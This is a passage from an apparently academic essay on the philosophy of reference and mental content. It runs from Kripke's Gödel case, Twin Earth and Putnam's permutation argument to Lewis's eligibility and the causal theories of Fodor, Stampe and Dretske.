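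Another of Kripke's objections is less damaging to Wilson's rule than the Gödel case, which is a problem for the rule itself. Caesar could have stayed out of Gaul, so "Caesar" can't *mean* "the man who conquered Gaul" or any similar list of deeds. The objection applies to Wilson because he went on to treat the name as a disguised description, but he could have given that up and kept his rule for finding out whom the name refers to.

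### Water on Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam made a parallel argument about words for kinds of stuff. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers has a long and complicated formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst, and falls as rain. People on Twin Earth call it "water".

Putnam then imagined both planets in 1750, when no one on either could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth would have described what they called "water" in exactly the same way. Yet Putnam held that Oscar's word applied to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, just as the words do today. If a traveller had brought Oscar a jug of XYZ and Oscar had called it water, he would have been wrong.

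The Twin Earth case differs from the Gödel case because Oscar's descriptions contain no mistake. His general descriptions fit H₂O and XYZ equally well, so they don't by themselves determine which liquid he refers to. Raatikainen therefore classes the example as an argument from ignorance.

A charitable interpreter can try to break the tie by using other sentences Oscar holds true, such as "This is water", said of the glass in his hand, and "There is water in the village well". These are true if "water" means H₂O and false if it means XYZ. Davidson's interpreter starts from such sentences, so Twin Earth is a less serious problem for Davidson than for someone who relies only on general descriptions.

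The jug is a harder case because, if "water" applied to both liquids, everything Oscar said about his glass, the well and the jug would be true. An interpreter who simply maximises truth should therefore prefer this wider meaning. To reject it, she has to find an assumption of Oscar's that it would make false, such as that all water is the same sort of stuff.

Searle tried to build such an assumption into the word's meaning. On his proposal, "water" means whatever has the same structure as the stuff causing *this* visual experience, said while looking at a glass of water. Jackman objects that the word would then change its meaning whenever the speaker mistook a glass of something else for water. He thinks the link to the present glass is only one of the speaker's assumptions. She also assumes that she has come across water many times before, and she would give up the claim about this glass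 first.

### McGinn on mostly false beliefs

Davidson had claimed that nobody can have a false belief about a thing without having endless true beliefs about it. Colin McGinn attacked this use of charity in "Charity, Interpretation, and Belief" (1977), which Jackman cites as an early and influential statement of the conflict between charity and causal views of reference. McGinn's criticism depends on Quine's distinction between relational and notional belief.

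In Quine's example, a man called Ralph believes that there are spies. This belief is notional, because Ralph can hold it without suspecting anyone in particular. If there is a certain man whom Ralph believes to be a spy, that belief is relational, because it relates Ralph to the man. Desires can also be notional or relational. Someone who wants a sloop may want one particular boat, or may be happy with any sloop.

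The two kinds of belief put different demands on an interpreter. To say that Ralph believes *that there are spies*, we have to credit him with the concept of a spy. To say *of* a man that Ralph believes him to be a spy, we can pick the man out in our own way, perhaps as the mayor, even if Ralph doesn't know that the man is the mayor.

McGinn denied that interpreters need charity in order to ascribe relational beliefs. He later extended the attack to notional ones, in McGinn (1986), *Radical interpretation and epistemology*. Kripke's cases provide the materials for the claim about relational beliefs, and we can put the argument in four steps:

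1. A person has relational beliefs about an object because she stands in a suitable relation to it, such as seeing it, remembering it or having acquired a name for it.
2. She can stand in that relation to an object and still be wrong about what it is like.
3. The relation itself does not require that she be right about the object more often than wrong.
4. So she can have beliefs about an object even though most of them are false.

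Suppose a hiker sees a boulder in the fog and takes it for a bear. He thinks it is alive and hungry, has noticed him, and has moved since he last looked. We would naturally say that he believes all this of the boulder, because the boulder is what he is looking at.

Davidson would reject the third step. He could point out that the hiker is right that the thing is solid, in front of him, and bigger than a dog, a mouse, a wasp and a grain of rice. If we count everything the hiker would agree to, he may have infinitely many true beliefs about the boulder. But these beliefs don't help Davidson much, because we could produce a similar list for practically anything the hiker might have been looking at. They also cause a problem for the conclusion in step 4, since "most of them are false" is no better defined than "most of them are true" when there are infinitely many beliefs. A more careful conclusion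 is that someone can be wrong in nearly everything he would say to describe a thing and still be thinking about it.

That is another reason to reject Davidson's doubt that the ancients had beliefs about the earth. They could believe *of* the earth that it was flat, even if they had nothing like our concept of a planet. Davidson may still be right that we should hesitate to ascribe that concept to them.

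As the Aristotle example shows, Wilson's rule allows most of a person's beliefs about a thing to be false, provided that nothing else fits them better. A counterexample therefore needs something else that does fit them better, such as a real bear behind the next ridge that is hungry and has noticed the hiker. The Gödel case meets this condition, because Schmidt fits Petra's beliefs better than Gödel does.

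### Counting what the speaker takes for granted

Petra's list of four opinions leaves out a lot. She would also agree that Gödel is the man her teacher was talking about. If we add this opinion and count it as true of Gödel, he has 3 points, but Schmidt still has 4. A similar opinion about her textbook might bring Gödel level at 4, and another about a second textbook might put him ahead. But whom she refers to can't depend on whether she learned the name from one book or two.

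Counting the new sentence in Gödel's favour is also difficult, because it is true of him only if Petra's teacher was talking about him. If the teacher knew no more than Petra does, then by Wilson's rule he was talking about Schmidt, and the sentence counts in Schmidt's favour. To get the right answer, we have to go back to people who knew Gödel personally and had hundreds of true beliefs about him. From there we reconstruct Kripke's chain, in which those people referred to Gödel, the people who learned the name from them can refer to him too, and so on down to Petra.

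Jackman has a better version of the reply. He includes everything the speaker is committed to, even things she has never said or thought about, and gives each commitment a weight. One commitment outweighs another if she would keep it and give up the other on learning that they can't both be true. (Her preferences may be circular, in which case the weights may not be definite.) On this view, a name refers to whatever makes the weightiest consistent set of her commitments true.

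Jackman thinks commitments about how memory and testimony work are among the weightiest. We all assume that if you remember meeting Peter, you must have met him. If we found a hermit who had lived cut off from everyone and by chance fitted all our beliefs about Thales, an early Greek philosopher, we would give up those beliefs rather than conclude that we had been talking about the hermit. Similarly, if Petra learned of the fraud, she would presumably say that Gödel stole the proof, not that Gödel was the man whose body turned up in Vienna. She would keep the link to the people who taught her the name and give up her belief about who proved the theorem. On Jackman's rule, she is therefore referring to Gödel.

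He has a reason for weighting commitments this way besides its giving the right answers. He argues that to understand someone, we should try to interpret her as she would interpret herself if she knew what we know. When she discovers that two of her commitments conflict, she keeps the one she holds more firmly, so an interpreter who respects her point of view should do the same on her behalf.

This preserves something recognisable as charity, but it also makes causal history decisive. Petra is committed to referring to whoever her use of the name comes from, and only the actual causal chain determines who that is. If the name had reached her through a different chain, she would have been talking about somebody else, even with the same commitment. Jackman accepts this. He thinks the world outside the speaker's head helps fix what she means, and that it does so because of what she takes for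 granted.

A causal theorist can reply that the chain would fix the reference anyway. A four-year-old who hears her parents discussing Gödel and announces that Gödel is clever seems to be talking about Gödel, but she may have no views about testimony. Jackman can say that she shows a commitment by accepting correction from her parents. If she shows no such commitment, he thinks we lose our reason for applying Kripke's verdict to her. So the two theories really differ over a child who never defers to anyone, but this is an unusual case, and I doubt that many people have firm opinions about it.

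Jackman and causal theorists also disagree about the order of explanation. Petra would say "Gödel stole it" if she learned the truth. For Jackman, her readiness to say so is part of what *makes* the name refer to Gödel. For a causal theorist, the name already refers to Gödel, and her reaction shows only that she understands how names work. The Gödel case can't settle this, because both theories imply that the name refers to Gödel. It does show that the simple count is wrong, though this assumes that competent speakers would react as Kripke did. Philosophers later tested that assumption with surveys.

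### Madagascar and the trouble with samples

Gareth Evans, an Oxford philosopher, gave the most famous counterexample to Kripke's chain account in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973). According to the history Evans relied on, "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors, misunderstood them, and applied it to the island off the coast. He meant to use the name as the sailors did, unlike the speaker who named the hedgehog, who meant to introduce a new use. If an initial naming and a series of such intentions were enough to fix reference, "Madagascar" would still refer to part of the mainland, but it now refers to the island.

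Wilson's rule gives the right result here, since nearly everything we believe about Madagascar is true of the island. Evans wanted to keep this result without making Petra's use of "Gödel" refer to Schmidt. He proposed that a name refers to the dominant *source* of the information that speakers associate with it, whether or not the information is true of that source. Our beliefs about Madagascar come mostly from people's dealings with the island, and Petra's beliefs about Gödel, though false, come mostly from reports about him. The proposal needs a careful account of what a source is, since Schmidt's proof is also among the causes of what Petra believes.

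Devitt's idea that people ground a name in its bearer many times gives a more purely causal answer. Sailors and mapmakers kept applying "Madagascar" to the island in front of them, until those encounters outweighed the name's older connection with the mainland. Devitt can't easily say how many encounters that took. This is a milder version of Wilson's problem with counting sentences, though perhaps nobody should expect a precise date for the change.

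The initial naming raises a further problem, because the causal connection alone doesn't settle what the speaker has named. Someone who points at a glass and says "Let's call this *water*" is also pointing at a liquid, a drink, some H₂O and a particular half-pint. Someone who points at a cat and says "Nana" is also pointing at an animal, the front half of a cat and, as Quine would add, a brief stage in the cat's life. Light from the cat reaches the speaker's eyes whichever of these she means to name.

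Raatikainen reports that Devitt and his co-author Kim Sterelny conceded this in 1987. They wrote that the person who introduces a name must use some general term, such as "animal" or "material object", so the theory has to be partly descriptive. Raatikainen thinks this is no great loss, since "animal" is far too general to identify one particular cat. That is a fair defence of a theory of names, but the theory still requires the namer to be right about something, and it is hard to say how much.

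Suppose our hiker mistakes the boulder for a bear and names it Bruno. If the general term "animal" has to be true of the thing he names, "Bruno" refers to nothing, and he can't later say, "Bruno turned out to be a boulder," which seems a perfectly good thing to say. If the term only has to be "material object," he can say it, but the front half of the boulder is a material object too. The general term must allow for his mistake but exclude the front half. The causal theorist also has to explain how the general term got its meaning, and can't always do so by appealing to another general term.

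The table compares what each rule implies about the cases. The column for Wilson's rule applies a simple count to the sentences given, or to the single remark in Paul's case. The column for Kripke's chain leaves out the later amendments by Evans and Devitt.

| Case | Wilson's count | Principle of humanity | Kripke's chain | Jackman's weighted commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra's "Gödel", if Schmidt proved the theorem | Schmidt | Gödel | Gödel | Gödel, if she would say that he stole it |
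| "Feynman", known only as some physicist | A tie among physicists | Feynman | Feynman | Feynman, if she means to use the name as others do |
| Oscar's "water" in 1750 | A tie on general descriptions | H₂O | H₂O, if speakers named a kind from local samples | H₂O, if he assumes that water is one kind of stuff |
| Paul's "the man with a martini" | The philosopher in the garden | The man in front of him | Not a name, so the rule doesn't apply | Left to a separate account of whom speakers have in mind |
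| "Madagascar" today | The island | The island | Part of the mainland | The island |

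## Putnam's permutations and Lewis's reply, 1974–1984

In the cases of Paul and Petra, truth-maximising charity picks out the wrong person. According to another argument, it can't pick out anyone or anything. If an interpreter may assign references to all of a speaker's words at once, then for any assignment that makes her sentences true, there are others that make exactly the same sentences true but give her words quite different references. This argument doesn't depend on a causal theory or on intuitions about Gödel.

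### Swapping a cat for a stone

In a simple example, the world contains only a cat, a dog and a stone. We describe it in a language with one name, "Nana", one predicate, "is an animal", and the usual logical words. On the ordinary assignment, "Nana" refers to the cat, and "is an animal" applies to the cat and the dog.

A permutation can swap the cat and the stone and leave the dog alone. The new assignment then has the stone wherever the ordinary one has the cat, and vice versa. So "Nana" refers to the stone, and "is an animal" applies to the stone and the dog.

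| Sentence | Ordinary assignment | Swapped assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana is an animal" | True, because the predicate applies to the cat | True, because the predicate applies to the stone |
| "Everything is an animal" | False, because of the stone | False, because of the cat |
| "Exactly two things are animals" | True (the cat and the dog) | True (the stone and the dog) |

We can do the same with any number of objects and words. Let I be the ordinary assignment and let π be a permutation, which sends each object to an object, never sends two objects to the same one, and leaves none out. The new assignment, I*, is then:

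- for a name a, I*(a) = π(I(a))
- for a predicate F, I*(F) = {π(x) : x is in I(F)}
- for a relation R, I*(R) = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) is in I(R)}

Since π never sends two objects to the same one, I*(a) is in I*(F) exactly when I(a) is in I(F). So "a is F" has the same truth value on both assignments. "Everything is F" also keeps its truth value, because F applies to every object on one assignment exactly when it does on the other. Longer sentences keep their truth values too, because these depend on the truth values of simpler sentences in the same way on both assignments.

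Three objects have six permutations, including the one that moves nothing, and in this example all six give different assignments. Ten objects have 3,628,800 permutations.

A rule that scores an assignment only by which sentences it makes true therefore can't choose between the cat and the stone. Adding more sentences or giving some of them more weight doesn't help. Wilson's rule avoided the problem because his interpreter already understood every word except "Caesar". If "is an animal" has to apply to the cat and the dog, "Nana" can't refer to the stone.

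Davidson's demand that T-sentences be laws doesn't rule out the swap, because we can make the same swap in every possible situation. For example, we can let "is asleep" apply to the stone in just those situations where the cat is asleep. "Nana is asleep" is then true in the same situations as before, although "Nana" refers to the stone.

In *The Inscrutability of Reference*, Williams (2005) illustrates the threat to interpretationism with the word "London". If the best theory of a language determines the facts about meaning, and permuted theories are equally good, there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. Davidson accepted a conclusion of this kind. According to Jackman's *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, Davidson thought that reference was only a device for working out the truth conditions of sentences, and that any permutation of a satisfactory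 theory would fit all the evidence equally well.

### A theory that cannot be false

A permutation keeps false sentences false. Putnam's model-theoretic argument, which he published in several versions from 1977, tries to get rid of the false ones too. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, restates it in his own words, warning that he isn't sure how well he understands Putnam. Its mathematical core has three steps:

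1. If a theory is consistent, there is some collection of objects, perhaps numbers, and some assignment to its words on which everything it says is true.
2. If the real world contains enough things, we can pair each of those objects with a different real thing.
3. We can then carry the assignment across the pairing, as we did with π, and everything in the theory is true of the real things.

Suppose somebody in the world of three objects believes that Nana is not an animal and that exactly one thing is an animal. Both beliefs are false on the ordinary assignment, but both are true if "Nana" refers to the stone and "is an animal" applies only to the dog. In that world, a theory lacks a true interpretation only if it contradicts itself or gets the number of objects wrong.

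Putnam used the argument against what he called metaphysical realism, the view that the world is independent of how we represent it and that even a theory that passed every test might be false. If our words refer to whatever would make our whole theory true, a theory that passed every test couldn't be false. Lewis found this incredible. He was certain that the argument had gone wrong, and thought the only question was where the mistake was.

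Lewis blamed an assumption he called global descriptivism. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, and the name will refer to that person if there is one. The name can fail to refer because the detective's other words already have meanings, and it's possible that no one fits them. Global descriptivism treats the entire vocabulary as if the detective had just introduced it, so no word has a settled meaning that could make the theory false.

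Truth-maximising charity has the same form. An interpreter who could choose all of a speaker's references at once, and cared only about making him right, could make him right about nearly everything. Davidson's interpreter has more evidence, since she matches "Es regnet" with rain before she assigns anything to its parts. This probably stops her from making the speaker infallible. But she still can't determine what his words refer to, because a permutation of reference leaves the truth conditions of whole sentences unchanged.

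### Causation and the sentence about causation

A causal theorist will object that "Nana" can't refer to the stone because the stone has nothing to do with anyone's use of the name. Putnam answers that this objection adds one more sentence to our theory, and that the sentence needs interpreting like any other.

We can add a fourth object to the small world, a written token of "Nana" that somebody produced on seeing the cat. The word "caused" relates the cat to the token on the ordinary assignment, and the stone to the token after the swap. "Nana caused this token" is therefore true on both assignments, so adding it to the theory doesn't rule out the stone as the referent of "Nana".

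Lewis replies that the causal theorist wants an interpretation on which names refer to the things that actually caused their use in the right way. Making the *sentence* about causation true is not enough. A driver who uses "thirty" to mean ninety can truthfully say "I'm doing thirty" while breaking the speed limit. Similarly, the swapped assignment fails however it reinterprets "caused", because the stone didn't cause the token.

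In *On Determining Reference* (1997), Devitt recounts that he made much the same reply in 1983, and that Putnam accused realists who reply this way of begging the question. Ernest Sosa called the result an impasse, but Devitt disagrees because he thinks Putnam only repeated his original objection.

Lewis explains why the exchange feels like an impasse. Whatever constraint on reference a philosopher proposes, a challenger can ask how the words used to state it got their reference. If she gives the same answer, she seems to beg the question, and if she gives a different one, the challenger can repeat the question. She can't win under these rules, but her first answer may still have been correct, and its words may refer as they do because of the constraint they describe.

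Lewis takes the main lesson of the paradox to be that we don't decide how reference works. He thinks the deeper source of the objection is the assumption that we do, which is tempting because language depends on human convention. If we did decide, any constraint on reference would be something we had stipulated, and the stipulation really would be more theory.

Lewis defends the causal theorist's right to reply but doesn't use the reply himself. He prefers causal descriptivism, on which a speaker associates "beech tree" with a description such as "the causal source of my uses of 'beech tree'". This view accommodates Kripke's cases and lets causal descriptions combine with ordinary ones. But it is still a description theory, and he admits that it gives no protection against Putnam's argument.

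### Why the ordinary relation matters

Devitt later decided that the causal reply wasn't "entirely adequate". Uses of "cat" are causally related to cats, but also in some way to dogs, since causal connections are everywhere. Let *reference\** be the relation that "cat" has to dogs and "Nana" has to Fido, the dog next door. If somebody can give a causal theory of reference, somebody else can surely find a causal relation that fits reference\*. The two relations are different, but a causal theorist should also explain why we should care about reference and not reference\*.

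Devitt contrasts fatherhood with the relation that Bill Clinton has to Newt Gingrich and Prince Philip has to Margaret Thatcher. Nobody studies that relation, because it explains nothing, whereas fatherhood explains why some people look alike. Reference, he argues, helps to explain what people do. A woman sees Nana, a cat, thinks that she loves that cat, and strokes her. If she had instead thought that she hated that dog, Fido, she might have chased him. An interpretation that relates her actual thought to dogs doesn't explain why she stroked a cat, or why seeing a cat gave her the thought.

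This brings Devitt closer to the interpretationists, who also choose contents that explain what people do. He can still say that the causal relation fixes reference, and that its use in explaining action shows only why the relation is important. But he concedes that the causal theory is unfinished. Putnam had also objected that our interests, not nature, distinguish *the* cause of a word from the background conditions. Devitt finds this objection implausible but admits that he has nothing interesting to say against it. He adds that if it were sound, psychology, economics and history would lose their central concepts as well.

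Jackman makes a similar point on Davidson's behalf, though Davidson himself had accepted the permutations. A theory of truth for Kurt's language is only one part of a theory of Kurt, which also has to make sense of his beliefs, desires and perceptions.

Jackman imagines Earth-2, a duplicate of Earth on which everything happens just as it does here. One interpretation of our language swaps everything on Earth with its counterpart on Earth-2. Kurt walks into a room, sees a cat on a mat, and says so. On this interpretation, he has said truly that there is a cat on a mat in a room on Earth-2.

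The interpreter now has to explain why he would say that, and each answer raises a further problem. If she says that he believes it, she has to explain why walking into a room here gave him a belief about a room there. If she adds that he sees the cat on Earth-2, she credits him with eyesight that no science of vision could explain.

Davidson had replied to causal theorists that the causal relations could be permuted too. Jackman answers that the interpreter is trying to understand Kurt and does so with the ordinary notions of seeing and causing. This resembles Lewis's and Devitt's replies to Putnam, except that Jackman derives the causal requirement from charity instead of adding it from outside. Charity must then make the speaker *intelligible*, because Jackman agrees that if it required only true beliefs, every permutation would be acceptable.

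Jackman's argument works well against Earth-2, but he doesn't claim that it removes all indeterminacy. The science of vision does little to help the interpreter choose between Quine's rabbits and rabbit-stages, for example. Jackman also relies on the idea that the best interpretation *makes* it the case that Kurt means what he does. Someone who thinks meanings are fixed independently of interpretation can reply that our dislike of strange interpretations is only a fact about us.

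### Solving for Karl

Lewis had set out a larger theory of this kind ten years before, in his paper about Karl. Given the physical facts, Lewis has three things to solve for: Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as he would express them, and the meanings of his sentences. Six principles constrain the solution:

- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants what he ought to, with allowances for his life history.
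- **Rationalization:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for how he moves. Of the things he could do, he does one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes to him, weighted by how likely he thinks they are.
- **Truthfulness:** Karl and his companions have a convention of speaking truly. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants not to shout it unless there is one, and expects the same of them.
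- **Generativity:** finitely many rules, preferably simple ones, give the meanings of all his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** what he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes, unless he has a reason to hide it.
- **Triangle:** a belief has the same content whether we state it in his language or in ours.

Unlike Davidson, Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires before the meanings of his sentences. He used Karl's evidence and all his behaviour, treating speech as just more behaviour. He thought Davidson's method relied too much on speech and wasted what we could learn from everything else Karl does.

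Lewis conceded in 1974 that the truth conditions of Karl's sentences don't settle what the words in them mean, unless some constraint besides generativity applies to the words. He wouldn't concede that Karl's beliefs and desires, or the truth conditions themselves, are also unsettled. If anyone proved that two different solutions satisfied every known constraint perfectly, he wrote, this would show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

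We can reasonably conclude that a constraint is missing, even if this looks like a refusal to concede, because we may be more confident that Karl has definite beliefs than that a list of six principles is complete. But until somebody finds the missing constraint, the list doesn't explain why his beliefs are definite.

### Eligible things

The principles could fail to decide between two interpretations of the same action. Suppose Karl is digging in his garden. On one interpretation, he thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of finding potatoes and a 10 per cent chance of getting only a saucer of mud, and he values potatoes at 10 and mud at 0. The expected utility of digging is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. On another interpretation, he expects mud with 90 per cent confidence and values mud at 10 and potatoes at 0. The expected utility is again 9, so both interpretations explain the digging equally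 well.

If Karl then finds potatoes and carries them happily into the kitchen, the second interpretation becomes hard to defend. But Lewis expected many others to fit everything Karl did and saw. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis therefore added limits on which beliefs and desires were intelligible. He excluded, for example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

He proposed a related limit for words in his reply to Putnam. Most of the classes that objects fall into are arbitrary collections, and only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. The second kind are more *eligible* to be meant. Lewis took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who had treated eligibility as all or nothing, and made it a matter of degree. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, green things do worse, and grue things do worse still. ("Grue" is an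 invented word that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined by then.)

The most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to these. Cats and pencils need long chains, but an arbitrary heap of objects needs a far longer one. The correct interpretation best balances the eligibility of the referents against the truth of the speaker's theory. Because Lewis doesn't specify exactly how to weigh the two, he expects some indeterminacy to remain.

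In the world of three objects, this favours the ordinary assignment, because a cat and a dog have more in common than a stone and a dog. The predicate decides the matter, since a stone is a perfectly good thing to name. A swap between cats and dogs is harder to exclude, because "cat" would then apply to dogs, and dogs are as natural a class as cats. The trouble is with other words, such as "weighs four kilos", which would have to apply to whichever dogs had taken the place of four-kilo cats. Those dogs might have nothing else in common.

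Eligibility also helps with Oscar's jug of XYZ. H₂O by itself is a more natural kind than H₂O and XYZ together, and an interpreter can cite that as a reason to say Oscar was wrong about the jug, even if Oscar had no opinion about whether all water was the same stuff. *Lewis on magnetism* stresses that naturalness makes some sentences false that would otherwise have come out true. Eligibility doesn't help much with Quine's rabbits, though. Lewis thought rabbit-stages were at most slightly less eligible than rabbits.

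### Is this still charity?

Eligibility looks like a separate constraint when treated as a rule about words. Lewis says it concerns the referents themselves, not the speaker's thoughts or her causal connections. Applying it can also make fewer of her statements true, which is the opposite of what truth-maximising charity does.

For beliefs and desires, by contrast, *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) treats the preference for natural contents as part of a broader presumption that people's attitudes are reasonable, as Elliott explains. We shouldn't interpret Karl as expecting the next emerald to be grue, because nobody with his experience would have reason to expect that. So naturalness is part of charity if charity means making people reasonable. Lewis thought it better to start with attitudes and go on to language, and he began with words in his reply to Putnam only because Putnam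 did.

Philosophers disagree about how central the reply to Putnam is to Lewis's thought. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on intentionality*, regards it as Lewis's most detailed treatment of how thought and language come to be about things. Elliott thinks commentators have overemphasized naturalness, which he considers one of several factors and not a particularly essential one.

Elliott also thinks they have misread the 1974 paper, and that Lewis was partly to blame. Lewis (1983) admitted in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". On the usual reading, Karl's beliefs are whatever would best fit his own evidence and behaviour. Elliott instead takes Lewis to mean that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour, and that such a state gets its content mainly from the causal role it typically plays in creatures of Karl's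 kind.

This role includes what the state *would* do. Karl may be afraid of clowns because he would run from one, even if he never meets one. The role also requires only modest rationality, so the best interpretation isn't the one that makes him as rational as possible.

Elliott uses the same reading to answer Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's charge of circularity. They object that Lewis needs to know what Karl experiences and what Karl's options are before he can work out what Karl believes. Elliott replies that Lewis meant to define experiences, beliefs, desires and choices together. A state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round if it also leads to the right beliefs and behaviour. This avoids the circle in principle, but Lewis only sketched the definitions.

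If Elliott is right, Lewis gives causes a much larger part in fixing content than the word "charity" suggests. He can also allow a mismatch between Karl's attitudes and his behaviour that an interpreter who looked only at Karl would miss. Karl might believe that he is a fool and want to be famous, although nothing he does makes that the best interpretation of him, because he is in the states that play the roles of that belief and that desire in other people.

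## Wild tokens and the problem of error, 1977–1990

On Elliott's reading, causes were only one part of Lewis's account of content. Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske, philosophers at the University of Wisconsin, tried to explain a mental symbol's meaning in terms of its causes, without mentioning anything that already has a meaning. Jerry Fodor, who believed that people think in an inner language made of such symbols, shared their aim but argued in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) that neither of them could explain how anyone ever believes anything false.

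### The crude causal theory

Suppose a pattern of firing in Ines's brain is her symbol for dogs, and call it DOG. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins quotes Fodor's statement of what Fodor called the crude causal theory. On this theory, DOG means *dog* if it is a law of nature that all and only dogs cause tokens of DOG.

Cummins explains that the theory needs the word "all" because if only some dogs caused DOG, the symbol would seem to mean just those dogs. The word looks absurd, since most dogs will never come near Ines, so the theorist can say instead that any dog *would* cause DOG if it had a fair chance. But a dog in front of Ines has a fair chance only if she is paying attention and draws the right conclusion from what she knows about dogs, and that knowledge already has content.

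Fodor replied that a physicist needs a great deal of theory to detect protons, but only the existence of a reliable link between protons and her symbol matters for meaning. He thought we could say that such a link exists without saying how it works. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the supposed stuff of heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. The definition picks something out but doesn't explain what it is. This complaint is fair if we want to understand what meaning is, but it matters less if we only want a sufficient condition for meaning, stated without semantic words, which is mostly what Fodor was looking for.

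The word "only" brings back the problem of the fox seen in bad light. Suppose a fox by the bins causes a DOG token in Ines one evening. The property shared by all and only the causes of DOG is now that of being a dog or a fox. So on the crude theory, DOG means *dog or fox*, and Ines was right about the animal by the bins.

Fodor traces the difficulty to the nature of causation. A picture can resemble a unicorn even though there are no unicorns, but something that doesn't exist can't cause anything. If a situation is a token's truth condition because it caused the token, then the situation did obtain and the token is true.

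A causal theorist might answer that a symbol gets its meaning from what *usually* causes it. Suppose dogs caused 970 of Ines's last 1,000 DOG tokens and foxes caused the other 30. The 30 would then be wild tokens, which mean *dog* although no dog caused them. But only 97 per cent of the causes were dogs, while all of them were dogs or foxes. If a symbol means whatever it correlates with best, DOG still means *dog or fox*. This is called the disjunction problem because "dog or fox" is a disjunction.

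We also can't discount the fox because foxes cause DOG unreliably. Cummins points out that the link becomes reliable if we describe the occasion in enough detail, such as this fox at this angle in this light. Some mistakes are reliable even without that detail. If a person always mistakes shrews for mice, shrews will trigger their MOUSE symbol every time.

### Four kinds of unwanted cause

Foxes are only one of the things that a causal theorist needs to exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental content distinguishes four kinds of cause that can produce a DOG token without being what DOG means:

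- **Lookalikes**, such as foxes in bad light and papier-mâché dogs.
- **Direct interference with the brain**, such as a dose of LSD, a tumour or a well-placed electrode.
- **Prompts**, such as the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?"
- **Intermediate causes**, such as the image of a dog on the retina.

If someone asks Ines about Fido and she thinks of a dog, the question has caused a DOG token. The token is wild, because the question isn't a dog. But Ines hasn't made a mistake, because she doesn't take the question for a dog, and she may be right that Fido is one. A theory that counted the question among the relevant causes would wrongly imply that DOG means *dog or question about Fido*.

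The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* therefore warns against treating the disjunction problem and the problem of false belief as the same. Boghossian gives a similar example in *Naturalizing Content*, in which the thought that platypuses aren't mammals leads someone to think that cows are. Although the first thought is false, the thought about cows is true. A theorist who could set aside every error would still have to explain why what prompts a thought isn't part of its content.

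Intermediate causes raise another difficulty, even when nothing goes wrong. If Ines sees a dog in broad daylight, the dog causes an image on her retina, and the image causes a token of DOG. The theorist has to explain why DOG stands for the dog and not the image, although both caused the token.

### Normal conditions

In 1977, Stampe proposed that only the causes that operate in normal conditions determine what something represents. In one of his examples, the number of rings in a tree stump represents the tree's age, because in a normal climate a tree adds one ring a year. After a drought the number may be wrong, but it still represents the tree's age. Similarly, we might say that DOG means *dog* because only dogs cause it when the light is good, nothing blocks the view and Ines hasn't taken LSD.

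This would handle the cases of the fox and the LSD if we can say which conditions are normal. Fodor doubted that we can, except for things that have a purpose. We know what voltmeters are for, so when one with corroded terminals reads zero, we say that the reading is wrong rather than a correct report of "no voltage or corroded terminals".

Fodor contrasts the voltmeter with a coin in his pocket. The coin's diameter varies slightly with the temperatures of the air and his body. If either temperature stays the same, the diameter tracks the other. We could therefore say that the diameter represents either temperature and treat the other as a background condition. Since the coin isn't for measuring anything, we have no reason to prefer one description.

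He also objects that a symbol might change its meaning when conditions change. Suppose wood-boring insects make some extra rings in Stampe's tree. Even if rings that form in normal conditions represent the tree's age, these rings might represent what the insects did. It follows only that the rings would have represented the tree's age correctly *if* conditions had been normal. Similarly, DOG might mean *dog* in daylight and *dog or fox* at dusk, in which case Ines made no mistake at the bins.

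It would be bizarre for a symbol to change its meaning every evening, but we think so because we assume that Ines uses DOG for one purpose throughout the day. Fodor thought that purposes could solve this part of the problem if they were natural, meaning that they didn't depend on anyone's intentions. Later theorists looked for such purposes in biology.

If a symbol means whatever causes it when a person's belief-forming mechanisms are working normally, then the beliefs she forms in those circumstances can't be false. In 1984, Fodor was willing to accept this surprising consequence. A healthy, attentive juror can believe a well-rehearsed liar, so "normal" has to require much more than good health and good light. Fodor compared the result to verificationism, the doctrine that the truth is what we would believe in ideal circumstances. He thought that if this was the price of a workable theory,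 "we ought simply to pay it."

He later turned against theories of this kind. Thoughts prompted by other thoughts are a decisive problem for them. If Ines is thinking about horses and her mind drifts to cows, nothing has gone wrong with her brain or her surroundings, but no cow caused her thought about cows. So even in perfect conditions, a symbol can be caused by something other than what it means.

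### The learning period

Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* began with a strict notion of information. A state carries the information that a dog is present only if, given that state, the probability that a dog is present is 1. If dogs cause the state only 97 per cent of the time, it doesn't carry this information. Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske had to explain how beliefs built from it could be mistaken.

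His answer was that a symbol acquires its meaning while a person is learning it. Suppose a teacher shows Ines dogs at close range and in good light until DOG occurs when, and only when, a dog is present. DOG then means *dog*. After the training, a fox may also cause DOG, but the meaning is already fixed, so that token is false.

Fodor raises three objections to Dretske's account. No particular moment separates learning a symbol from using it in earnest. Truth and falsehood surely don't depend on when somebody declares the learning over. The account also covers only learned symbols, so it can't explain how an innate belief could be false.

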